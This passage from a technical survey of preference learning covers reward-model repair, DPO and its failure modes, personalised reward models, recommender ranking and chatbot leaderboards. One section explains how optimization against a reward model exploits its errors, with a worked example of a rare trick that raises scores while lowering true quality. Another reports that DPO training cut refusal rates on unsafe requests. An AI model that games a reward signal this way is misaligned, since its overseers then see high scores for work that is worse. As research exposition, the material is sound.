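Because the head is linear, Liu and colleagues could repair it without retraining. For each type of flaw, they found a direction by averaging the difference between the two embeddings over pairs in which the model had preferred the flawed response. They then multiplied θ's component along those directions by a strength α and subtracted the result from θ. If θ is (2, 1) and the flaw's direction is (0, 1), α = 1 changes θ to (2, 0), so that direction no longer affects the score. With α = 1.25, θ becomes (2, −0.25), so moving in that direction lowers the score.

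This raised accuracy on the targeted flaws by an average of 21.1 points, compared with about 7 points for the better of two retraining methods. The chosen α was above 1 for all eight models, so the repaired heads penalize these directions, which could lower the scores of good responses that share them. Accuracy on other flaws changed little on average, but one model's accuracy on hard mathematics questions fell from 36% to 29%.

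### How optimization exploits errors

Picking the highest-scoring response also favours responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose each response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, the best-scoring of 500 responses will have a score of about 4.3 and a true quality of about 2.1. Picking it still helps, but about half of its score is error.

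Rare large errors are worse. Suppose one response in 100 also contains a trick that lowers its true quality by 1 but raises its score by 9.

| Responses to pick from | Chance that at least one contains the trick | Average true quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | about 0 |
| 10 | 10% | about 0.9 |
| 500 | 99% | about −0.2 |

As optimization increases, the responses first improve and then get worse. A benchmark of random pairs would hardly reveal the problem, since only 2% of pairs would contain the trick. Reinforcement learning can search even more thoroughly, because it makes a successful trick more common with every update. Penalties for moving away from the starting policy and pessimism about uncertain scores limit this search, but they don't correct the reward model's errors.

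In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) use the same kind of search to find errors that people can then correct. They look for pairs in which humans clearly prefer one response but an ensemble's average prediction favours the other. Nobody has judged the new pairs yet, so the search targets disagreement within the ensemble, measured by the variance of its predicted probabilities. If three models give one response a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, the variance is 0.11. If all three give it 90%, the variance is zero.

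Two language models carry out the search as a Stackelberg game. The Leader first writes a response to a prompt, trying to keep the variance low. The Follower sees that response and writes an alternative that makes the variance high. The Leader learns to write responses that are hard to attack, so the Follower can't keep exploiting the weaknesses of one fixed set. Penalties keep both players close to their starting policies, and Formenti and colleagues prove that the game then has a unique equilibrium. At this equilibrium, the Follower's probability of writing a response is proportional to that response's starting probability times exp(variance/τ), where τ is the strength of the Follower's penalty.

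In small experiments, an artificial judge supplied the true preferences. On new prompts, the trained players produced more pairs than the starting policies did where the ensemble's members disagreed strongly with each other and the ensemble reversed the judge's preference. This supports using disagreement to decide which pairs people should judge next, but Formenti and colleagues point out that the models can also agree on a wrong answer. In the padding example, every member of the ensemble would learn nearly the same weight on length, so they would barely disagree. To find that error, people would have to compare responses that differ in length but are equally complete.

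## Direct preference optimization

RLHF fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains the policy against it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a developer can fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a reward model. The method, DPO, still uses the Bradley–Terry loss, but it computes the scores from the policy's probabilities.

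### The derivation

For a prompt x, reinforcement learning looks for the policy π that maximizes the average score minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy π_ref:

Σ π(y|x)·[r(x,y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))],

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from π_ref. The best policy has the same form as in Kallus's model with an unknown curve. With its normalizing term written out, it is

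π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The score is then

r(x,y) = β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x).

To prove that no policy does better, one can put this expression for r into the objective. π_ref cancels and what remains is

β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

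Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible text. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the scores of two responses:

P(y preferred to y' in context x) = σ(β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β·log(π*(y'|x)/π_ref(y'|x))).

This is a Bradley–Terry model in which each response's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. DPO replaces π* with a trainable policy π_θ, where θ now stands for the policy's parameters, and minimizes the usual −log σ loss. The resulting score is called the policy's implicit score.

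Suppose the reference policy writes the warm reply with probability 0.1 and the blunt reply with probability 0.3. An annotator prefers the warm one, and β is 1. Training starts at the reference policy, so both implicit scores are 0, the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If training moves both probabilities to 0.2, the scores become log 2 = 0.69 and log(2/3) = −0.41. The difference is 1.10, so the predicted preference for the warm reply rises to 75% and the loss falls to 0.29. The policy now writes the two replies equally often despite the 75% prediction, because the implicit score measures how far a probability has moved from the reference.

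With β = 0.1, the same change would give a prediction of only 53%. Reaching 75% would require multiplying the odds between the replies by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Making each token of a 100-token reply about 12% more probable is enough to do this.

In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons.

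Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the implicit form loses no generality. Adding a term that depends only on the prompt can turn any reward function into the implicit score of some policy. But that policy can be any probability distribution over responses, and a real network can't represent all of them.

### Log-linear policies

The connection with linear scores is clearest for a log-linear policy, in which π_θ(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(θ·ψ(x,y)) for some embedding ψ. The implicit score is then βθ·ψ(x,y) minus a term that depends only on the prompt, so the difference between two responses' scores is

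βθ·(ψ(x,y) − ψ(x,y')).

DPO therefore fits the same logistic regression as a linear reward model, with weights βθ. If the reward model uses the same embedding and reinforcement learning uses the same β, both methods produce the same policy.

Language models are not log-linear in this sense, because they normalize their probabilities at every token and each normalizing term depends on the text so far. Two responses usually diverge after a few words, and from then on their normalizing terms don't cancel.

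### Two kinds of realizability

Reward realizability means that the reward-model class contains the true scores, up to a shift for each prompt. Policy realizability means that the policy class contains π*. π* depends on β and the reference policy as well as on the scores, so changing β can move π* outside the policy class. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for linear scores and a log-linear reference policy, π* is log-linear if the policy's embedding can express every linear score that the reward model's embedding can.

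*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of what happens when only one assumption holds. Responses A, B and C have true scores of 1, 1 and 0, and a one-dimensional embedding places them at 1, −1 and 0. C lies midway between A and B, so no linear score can rank both A and B above C. If people compare all pairs equally often, A's wins over C push the weight up and B's push it down by the same amount, so the fitted weight is 0.

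Suppose first that the policy is log-linear in this embedding and the reward model is unrestricted. The reward model learns the true scores, and reinforcement learning then finds the best policy in the class. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, that policy outputs A almost every time, for an average score of nearly 1. Outputting B almost every time is equally good. DPO has to fit the comparisons with the restricted policy, so the policy's weight stays at 0 and the policy remains uniform, with an average score of 0.67.

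Now suppose the reward model is linear and the policy is unrestricted. The reward model gives all three responses the same score, so reinforcement learning leaves the policy uniform. DPO instead learns π*, which almost never produces C.

Collecting fresh comparisons during training doesn't fix DPO's shortfall in the first case, even with a sampling scheme designed for it. When both assumptions fail, either method can perform better. If the reward model can express exactly the same scores that the policy can express implicitly, ordinary DPO and RLHF perform equally, and DPO with fresh comparisons can outperform both.

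Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness model to supply the true scores. They restricted the policy by freezing half its layers, and the reward model by training only its head and last layer. RLHF did better than DPO with the true reward model and a restricted policy, while DPO did better with a restricted reward model and a full policy. The first comparison heavily favours RLHF because it uses the true reward model, which a developer never has.

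In practice, the policy's task is probably harder than the reward model's for a network of a given size. A reward model only has to score finished responses, whereas the policy has to choose each token according to how well the text is likely to continue. Suppose the reference policy finishes an opening well half the time, with a score of 2, and badly half the time, with a score of 0. With β = 1, the opening's value under π* is log(½e² + ½) = 1.43. This value depends on how the reference policy tends to continue the text as well as on annotators' preferences. However, developers may use a much smaller network for the reward model, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, which combined a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion.

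### When DPO makes the policy worse

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* gives an example in which DPO lowers the average score even with unlimited data. The example uses the same log-linear policy, but A, B and C now have true scores of 1, 2 and 0. The policy's single weight can raise A's probability only by lowering B's. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the result depends on which pairs people compare.

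| Training | Probability of A, B, C | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons between A and C | 67%, 9%, 24% | 0.85 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons between A and B | 19%, 51%, 31% | 1.20 |
| Correct reward model, then the best policy in the class | 9%, 67%, 24% | 1.42 |

Comparisons between A and C raise the weight because A beats C, and B loses probability even though nobody judged it to be bad. If the other two pairs are equally common, the policy moves in the wrong direction whenever A–C pairs make up more than about 65% of the comparisons. The reference policy covers all three responses well, so good coverage alone doesn't prevent the problem.

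The paper's remedy, AuxDPO, adds an extra number to the implicit score of every response in the training data. These numbers can account for score differences that the policy can't represent. A constraint keeps them from also accounting for what the policy should learn. Weighted by the reference probabilities, they must have no effect on the direction in which reinforcement learning would first move the policy. In the example, this forces A and B to have the same extra number. Setting that number to 1.5 and the policy's weight to −0.5 reproduces all three score differences exactly, so the result no longer depends on how often each pair appears in the data. The policy then has an average score of 1.20, still below 1.42, because AuxDPO is guaranteed to reach the best policy only when β is large.

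In the paper's main test, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 25.4% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, before training. After training on general preference data, it answered 27.1% correctly with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro, the figures were 46.6% and 52.0%. The gains are substantial, but they don't show that the theory explains them, because the theory describes policies that stay very close to the reference.

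### How many comparisons each method needs

For linear rewards with d_R weights and log-linear policies with d_P weights, Nika and colleagues derived upper and lower bounds on the average score lost through estimation error. When both kinds of realizability hold, and leaving out coverage and logarithmic factors, the loss after n comparisons is of the order of

√(d_R/n) with a reward model, and d_P/(βn) with DPO.

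Staying near the reference policy also adds error, which grows with β. Reducing β lowers this error but increases DPO's estimation error. The best compromise is a β of about √(d_P/n), which gives DPO a total error of about the same size. The two methods' errors then differ only because of dimension. If the reward has 1,000 weights and the policy has 4,000, DPO needs about four times as many comparisons for the same error.

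For a fixed β, the bounds suggest that DPO improves faster as n grows. This difference can't hold in general, because the two methods produce the same policy when they share an embedding and use the same β. At least one of the bounds must be loose in that case.

If the true reward isn't linear, the reward-model bound gains a constant error that more data can't remove. Nika and colleagues show that DPO's extra error can shrink if β falls as n grows and the divergence between the best log-linear policy and π* stays bounded. Bounded divergence is a strong condition, because a smaller β makes π* more extreme and so harder for a log-linear policy to match.

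A reward model can also outperform DPO when the dimensions are equal. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which the true reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. A reward-model estimator that uses this sparsity has a squared error of about k·log(d)/n, while DPO's is at least of order d/n once n is large. DPO lacks this advantage because its target for the first token includes the value of likely continuations, which can involve all d features.

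The practical gain may be modest. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that effective reward models can use 4.2% to 7.5% of their features. With 4,096 features, d is then only 1.6 to 2.9 times k·log(d), ignoring constants. The estimator that achieves this rate is also hard to compute, and ordinary maximum likelihood doesn't exploit sparsity. Still, when Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a separate reward model learned preferences better than DPO's implicit scores did as the data became scarcer.

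### Why preferred responses become less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of the responses that annotators preferred, as in the experiments by Bareilles and colleagues. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit scores. Suppose each response starts with a probability of 0.10, and training reduces the preferred one to 0.05 and the rejected one to 0.01. With β = 1, the predicted preference rises from 50% to 83% and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.18, while the total probability of all other responses rises by 0.14.

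A fall in the preferred response's probability is sometimes correct. If the preferred response has a score of 1, the rejected response 0, and a third response 4, then with a uniform reference and β = 1 the best policy lowers the preferred response's probability from 33% to 5%. The fall is a problem when the probability moves to a response worse than the preferred one.

Training a model to prefer one answer to another can lower the probability of the preferred answer. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and they produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

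In their explanation, each token has a fixed vector, and its logit (the number that determines its probability) is the dot product of that vector with the hidden state. Training on a comparison moves the hidden state towards the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and the vectors are (2, 1) for "No", (3, 0) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes", where the first coordinate measures negativity. "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1), which points away from negativity. Moving the hidden state by this amount changes the three logits by −1, −3 and +3. If the probabilities were 80%, 10% and 10%, they become 13%, 0.2% and 87%. "No" is now more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has become the most likely token.

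The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues trained two models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of each model's own responses. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were already refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B.

To find the pairs responsible, they add up the hidden states that the model uses to predict a response's tokens. If S⁺ and S⁻ are the sums for the preferred and rejected responses, the pair's score is

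S⁺·S⁻ − S⁺·S⁺.

This is the two-item monotonicity test described earlier, with summed hidden states as embeddings. In experiments on subsets of 512 pairs, preferred responses lost more probability when the score was higher. Edit distance, a measure of how similar two texts look, didn't predict the losses.

### Proposed repairs

One fix is to discard the pairs with high scores. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, DPO raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more brought the problem back, so this fix discards most of the data. Another fix is to add a standard supervised loss on the preferred responses. This also prevented the drop in refusal rates, but filtering raised them more.

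Other repairs change the loss. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term that keeps the total probability of each pair roughly constant, so widening the gap has to raise the probability of the preferred response. This is a drawback when both responses are poor, because the best policy would make both less likely. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the Kullback–Leibler penalty with other measures of distance from the reference policy.

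How much a developer needs these repairs depends on the task. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless in general instruction following, where many other responses are about as good as the preferred one. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that in a small Pythia model, the lost probability went to outputs the model was already confident in. This shift is harmless only if those outputs are good. In mathematics, few responses are correct, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO reduced performance on mathematics and reasoning.

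## Recommender systems, personalised reward models and rankings of language models

So far the context has mostly been a prompt, and every annotator has shared one score. The context can also be a person, and the items can be films, products or whole language models. Recommender systems, personalised reward models and some rankings of language models all compute the score as an inner product,

r(x,y) = w_x·h_y,

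where the vector w_x describes the context and h_y describes the item. People choose between items within one context, so their choices only carry information about w_x·(h_y − h_y').

| Use | Context | Item | What developers learn from choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender system | a user | a film or product | a vector for each user and each item |
| Personalised reward model | a user and a prompt | a response | features of responses, and a weight vector for each user |
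| Prompt-dependent ranking | a prompt | a language model | a weight vector for each language model |

If developers know one set of vectors in advance, they can find the other by ordinary logistic regression. If they have to learn both, the loss is no longer convex, because it depends on products of unknowns. The choices then can't determine the two sets of vectors separately, just as they can't determine a reward model's head and embedding separately.

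Search engines and recommenders often compute both vectors with neural networks. *Policy Regret for Embedding Model Routing* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2026) describes the two-tower architecture as standard. This architecture embeds the query and the item separately and uses the inner product of their vectors as the score. The system can compute the item vectors in advance, so answering a query only requires finding the items with the largest inner products. This scoring method limits which rankings the system can produce. With two coordinates, ten items can appear in at most 90 orders as the query changes, out of 3.6 million possible orders. Real systems use more coordinates, but they also have far more items. When Dai and colleagues compared two embedding models on a collection of Amazon products, each model's top 30 included good products that the other's missed.

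### Learning from clicks and purchases

Most shops and video sites have few explicit comparisons, but they do have records of what each user clicked, bought or watched, known as implicit feedback. *BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2012), the online version of a 2009 conference paper, turns these records into comparisons. Earlier methods labelled each purchase 1 and everything else 0, then trained a model to predict the labels. A model that fitted those labels exactly would score every unbought item 0, so it could not rank the items it is meant to recommend.

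Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR) assumes instead that if user u bought item i and did not buy item j, then u prefers i to j. It chooses the vectors that maximize

Σ log σ(w_u·(h_i − h_j)) − λ‖Θ‖²,

where the sum runs over all such triples (u, i, j) and Θ contains all the user and item vectors. The first term is the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood with the user as the context. The second is a penalty on large vectors, which comes from a normal prior.

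One of the paper's datasets, from an online shop, has 10,000 users, 4,000 products and 426,612 purchases, which give about 1.7 billion triples. The training algorithm therefore draws triples at random and takes a small step for each. If e = 1 − σ(w_u·(h_i − h_j)) is the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome, and α is the step size, the updates are

w_u ← w_u + α·(e·(h_i − h_j) − λ·w_u)

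h_i ← h_i + α·(e·w_u − λ·h_i)

h_j ← h_j − α·(e·w_u + λ·h_j).

The algorithm printed in the paper adds the λ terms instead of subtracting them, which must be a slip, because the penalty is supposed to shrink the vectors. Suppose a user's vector is (1, 0.5), the bought item's is (0.2, 0.4) and the unbought item's is (0.6, 0.2). The scores are 0.4 and 0.7, so the predicted chance that the bought item wins is 43%. One step with α = 0.5 and no penalty moves the user towards the bought item and away from the other, and moves the two items in opposite directions, which raises the predicted chance to 60%. Training is much slower if the triples are taken user by user instead of at random, because many steps in a row then involve the same user and the same purchase.

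The BPR objective is closely related to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a standard measure of ranking quality. For one user, the AUC is the fraction of bought–unbought item pairs in which the bought item scores higher. Each pair counts as 1 if it is ordered correctly and 0 if not, so the AUC provides no useful gradient for training. BPR replaces this step function with the smooth function log σ. It also gives more weight to users with many purchases, because they contribute more triples to its sum, whereas the AUC is averaged over users.

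In tests on the shop data and on a sample of Netflix ratings with the star values removed, models trained with BPR beat the same kinds of model trained in other ways. With 8 coordinates per vector, BPR did about as well on Netflix as a weighted squared-error method did with 128. But Rendle and colleagues scored every method by AUC, which BPR approximately maximizes and the squared-error method doesn't. A high AUC can also overstate how useful the recommendations are. On the Netflix sample, ranking films by their popularity in the test data reached 0.879. And if a product has an AUC of 0.99 in a shop with 4,000 products, about 40 others rank above it, so a user who looks at the first ten recommendations won't see it.

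### Unseen items count as losers

A user who hasn't bought an item may dislike it or may never have seen it. Rendle and colleagues acknowledge this, but BPR treats the item as losing the comparison in both cases.

Suppose 30% of the users who see product A buy it, and likewise for product B, but a shop shows A to 90% of its users and B to 10%. Then 27% of users buy A and 3% buy B. If the purchases are independent, 92% of the users who buy exactly one of the two buy A, and BPR treats all of them as preferring A. The fitted score difference for these users would be about 2.5, although they like the products equally. A shop that uses these scores to decide what to show will show A even more often.

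This problem can't be detected from how well the model fits. Among users with similar tastes, the bought and unbought items in BPR's triples are close to independent draws. A Bradley–Terry model can represent such data whatever people prefer, by the theorem of Pukdee and colleagues described earlier. An item's score then measures how much more often it appears among purchases than among the items users didn't buy, and exposure affects that as much as taste does. The number of triples also overstates the amount of evidence, because one purchase in the shop data produces almost 4,000 triples from a single decision.

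A language model that writes recommendations can learn from the same triples. With the user's history as the prompt, DPO replaces w_u·h_i with the policy's implicit score for recommending i and otherwise keeps the form of the loss. The problem of unseen items remains because it comes from the data.

Tournesol, a platform for scoring YouTube videos, asks people to compare two videos explicitly instead of inferring their preferences from clicks. Someone who has watched both videos can give a real preference between them. Fageot and colleagues, three of whom are affiliated with Tournesol, say their linear generalized Bradley–Terry models apply directly to the collaborative scoring of social-media content. They also mention Climpact, a platform whose users judge which of two activities pollutes more. Explicit comparisons take effort, so there are far fewer of them than clicks, and most videos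 will never appear in one. Much of a video's score then has to come from features such as its channel. The people willing to make comparisons may also have different tastes from those who only watch.

### One weight vector per person

In early 2025, three groups independently proposed nearly the same model for personalising a reward model. A user u has the score

r_u(x,y) = w_u·φ(x,y),

where the features φ are the same for everyone and the weights w_u belong to one person. Suppose φ has two coordinates, conciseness and formality, and one response is ahead by 1 on conciseness and behind by 1 on formality. A user with weights (1.5, 0.5) prefers it 73% of the time, and a user with weights (0.2, 1.2) prefers it 27% of the time.

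Each training comparison must be labelled with an anonymous identifier for its annotator. The developer fits the shared network and the annotators' weights together. When a new user arrives, the developer freezes the network and fits only that person's weights, which is a logistic regression with a few unknowns. Nobody has to name the features or explain their preferences.

The three versions differ in the user weights they allow, which affects which people they can represent. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, require each user's weights to be at least zero and to sum to 1. A taste for long answers and a taste for short ones then need separate features, since nobody can have a negative weight on length. The model also can't represent differences in consistency, because a careful user and an erratic user with the same tastes should have weights in the same proportions but of different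 sizes, which is impossible if both sets sum to 1. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, and Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, allow any weights.

Because the features and weights multiply each other, training can get stuck in poor solutions. Shenfeld and colleagues find starting values by applying singular value decomposition to a matrix with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. This approximates the matrix by a product of two smaller ones. They then improve the values by maximum likelihood, with a penalty on large user weights. Without either step, results varied much more between training runs. In tests with 40 answers per user, using more than six features brought little further improvement.

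### Which people should make the comparisons

Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between a fixed model's loss on the training data and its loss over the whole population, when every rater makes the same number of comparisons. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters can't bring the bound to zero, because those raters may be unrepresentative. Suppose the loss, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, has a variance of 0.04 within raters and 0.01 between them. If 100 raters make 100 comparisons each, the bound at 95% confidence is 0.043. If 10,000 raters make one comparison each, it is 0.006.

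Under this bound, it is therefore best to have as many raters as possible, but each rater also has to make enough comparisons to show what is consistent in their choices. If a rater makes only one comparison and can have any weights, some weight vector fits that comparison perfectly under almost any features, so the network can't learn from it which features matter.

The users also have to differ in their weights. If they all had the same weights, their choices would reveal only one combination of the features, and a new user with other tastes would need combinations that the network had not learned. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026), a theoretical study of this model, makes the diversity of users its central condition.

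Existing datasets often have the wrong structure for learning individual preferences. Shenfeld and colleagues needed several people's judgments of the same pair of responses, which few datasets contain, so for much of their work they used language models to simulate users. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) points out that some personalisation benchmarks include each user's history but no preferences, so they can't be used to fit personal weights.

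### How much personal weights add

Bose and colleagues used 4,096-coordinate embeddings from a frozen reward model. They compared a single linear score for everyone with several shared linear scores that each user weights differently. The table gives prediction accuracy for users not in the training data.

| Data | Comparisons from each new user | One shared score | Personal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
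| PRISM: conversations with chatbots, 643 new users | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, 100 comparisons from each training user | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, 150 comparisons from each training user | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PersonalLLM: simulated users with very different tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| PersonalLLM: simulated users with similar tastes | 9 | 93.1% | 96.1% |

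The gain from personalisation on the Reddit data fell from 6.2 points to 2.4 when each of the 20 training users supplied 50 more comparisons, because the shared score improved so much. The shared score had been short of data, with 4,096 weights to learn from 2,000 comparisons before the addition and 3,000 after it. On PRISM, it had about 2,500. Some of the apparent benefit of personalisation may therefore come from a better way to learn from few comparisons.

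The PRISM result is the most impressive and the hardest to explain. Four two-way questions allow only 16 patterns of answers, yet the answers appear to raise accuracy by 10 points. Either people fall into a few recognisable types, or the shared features would have improved predictions even with the same weights for everyone. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses a control that can separate these explanations, predicting each person's choices with weights fitted to the whole population, to a randomly chosen other user, and to that person. The gain from using a person's own weights instead of another user's is the part that comes from personalisation.

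Barreto and colleagues used simulated users in their experiments, so the true preferences were known. They defined 13 simple features of a response, such as its length and number of adverbs, and each user either liked or disliked each one. The reward model had to learn its own features from the comparisons. With 10 comparisons from a new user, it predicted about 70% of that user's preferences correctly, and with 30 it adapted well. Retraining just the last layer of an ordinary reward model for each user didn't help, which suggests that a network trained on pooled comparisons may discard the features that distinguish people.

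Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance when given the same ten comparisons in a prompt. But with simulated users of this kind, researchers can choose how valuable personalisation appears. If each user is equally likely to like or dislike every feature, the population is evenly split on every pair, and no shared score can beat 50% accuracy. A more realistic test used existing reward models as the users. The researchers removed the examples on which nearly all the reward models agreed, and personal weights then matched or beat the shared score in most cases.

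The most direct evidence comes from 28 volunteers recruited by Shenfeld and colleagues. Each answered 15 questions, which determined their weights, and then chose 15 times between GPT-4o's default answer and a version adapted to those weights. They chose the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. The features came entirely from simulated users, so a system trained on real people might do better. But the volunteers never saw answers adapted to somebody else, so they may have preferred some of the adapted answers because of changes that nearly everyone likes.

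The choice of questions matters when people will only answer a few. Shenfeld and colleagues look for the direction in which a user's weights are most uncertain, then generate two responses that differ in that direction. Past questions reduce this uncertainty less if their answers were predictable. On simulated preferences, 15 questions chosen this way did as well as more than 40 random ones.

Even then the weights remain uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises the earlier methods for using a single best estimate of them, and for fitting each new user separately when other people's weights show which combinations are common. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) concludes that success at personalisation depends more on a model's architecture and how efficiently it uses data than on its size.

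### Leaderboards and style

A public leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena's treats language models as players in a tournament and fits a separate score for each, using the logistic regression on one-hot embeddings described earlier.

Voters may favour long or heavily formatted answers. A leaderboard can adjust for this in the same way that sports models adjust for home advantage, by adding the differences in style to the log-odds:

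log-odds(A over B) = s_A − s_B + β·(style of A's answer − style of B's answer).

Here s_A and s_B are the adjusted scores, and β is a set of weights on features such as length and the number of headings or lists. Chatbot Arena calls this style control. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.41, and its answers are always one unit longer. If the weight on length is 0.3, the adjusted score difference is 0.41 − 0.3 = 0.11, and A would win only 53% of the time with answers of equal length.

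As with home advantage, estimating β requires votes in which the difference in length varies. If A's answers are longer because they cover more of what the user asked, the adjustment removes a real advantage. The regression can't distinguish that case from padding, so the adjusted ranking is better read alongside the unadjusted one than as a correction to it.

### Scores that vary with the prompt

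One score per model also hides differences between subjects. Suppose model A scores 0.8 higher than model B on coding prompts and 0.8 lower on medical ones. A then wins 69% of the time on code and 31% on medicine. If half of the prompts are about code and the rest about medicine, the leaderboard shows a tie. If 80% are about code, A wins 61% overall and ranks first. Neither result shows that B is better on medical prompts, which a hospital would need to know when choosing a model.

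Voters can differ, as well as prompts. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranks language models separately for each user and measures how well each ranking agrees with the ranking pooled across all users.

*Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lets scores depend on the prompt. It represents the prompt as a vector x and gives language model i the score x·θ_i. With 1,000 coordinates and 50 models, there are 50,000 weights to estimate from the same votes, instead of 50 scores. *Fisher Random Walk* (Zhang, Belloni and colleagues, 2025) drops the linear form and lets each model's score be any function of the prompt's embedding that a neural network can learn reasonably well.

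A neural network's estimates have errors that ordinary confidence intervals don't account for. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate one number for two models and a domain such as medicine, instead of putting an interval around the score for each prompt. This number is the average difference between the two models' scores on prompts in that domain, multiplied by the domain's share of all prompts. They correct the network's estimate of it with the residuals, which are the differences between the actual votes and the predicted probabilities.

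When comparing two models, A and C, it is hard to decide how much weight each vote should get, because votes between other models also carry information and A and C may never have been compared directly. The solution has an exact analogy in electrical circuits. Each pair of models is a wire whose conductance is the number of votes between them multiplied by p(1−p), where p is the probability that one beats the other. If one unit of current flows in at A and out at C, the voltage across a wire is the weight given to that pair's residuals.

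Suppose A, B and C are equally good on the prompts in question, and each pair has 100 votes. Every wire then has a conductance of 25. The standard error of the score difference between A and C is 0.20 with their direct votes alone, and 0.16 with the route through B added. Each vote on that route gets half the weight of a direct vote. The analogy also saves computation. For 129 models, it requires 129 voltages instead of the 8,256 functions of the prompt needed to find the weights separately for every pair.

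Zhang and colleagues prove that no regular estimator can have a smaller error with large amounts of data, provided that the network's estimates are accurate enough. They extend the method to many comparisons at once, and to a target audience whose prompts are distributed differently from those in the data. These results assume that the Bradley–Terry model holds for each prompt. The lopsided votes between related models described earlier suggest that it doesn't hold exactly, and the intervals don't account for the resulting error.

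### Choosing a model for each prompt

Prompt-dependent scores also allow routing, which means sending each prompt to the model likely to answer it best. Lu and colleagues consider a system that learns while it is in use. For each prompt, it picks a main model and an opponent and observes which answer people prefer. At first it usually picks the model that looks best but sometimes tries another at random, and later it always picks the one that looks best. After T prompts, the average shortfall in the main model's score shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, apart from minor factors.

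Linear scores aren't always the right form. Dai and colleagues study how to choose between several two-tower recommenders when the feedback is a noisy reward for the recommended item instead of a comparison. The query affects both which items a recommender picks and how good those items are for the user. These two effects multiply in the expected reward, so it is approximately quadratic in the query, and a routing rule that is linear in the query would not capture this dependence.

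Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, separate collecting votes from routing prompts. With a fixed total number of comparisons, they collect more on the pairs that contribute most to the uncertainty. They also allow for preference cycles by defining the target scores for each prompt as the best Bradley–Terry fit to all pairs of models, weighted equally. In their simulations, existing rules for choosing informative pairs sometimes did worse than choosing at random.

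They tested the method on three sets of votes. They sorted the prompts into eight categories, such as coding and roleplay, gave each model a score in each category, and measured how often the learned preferences between models agreed with individual votes.

| Votes | Comparisons used | Adaptive choice of pairs | Random choice of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, six models from 2023 | 100 | nearly 80% | barely above guessing |
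| LMArena, five leading models from 2025 | 300 | close to guessing | close to guessing |

On a third dataset, about 33,000 older Arena votes, the adaptive method again did substantially better than random choice. The older datasets include models of very different strength, such as GPT-4 and the much weaker LLaMA 13B, so a few well-chosen comparisons are very informative.

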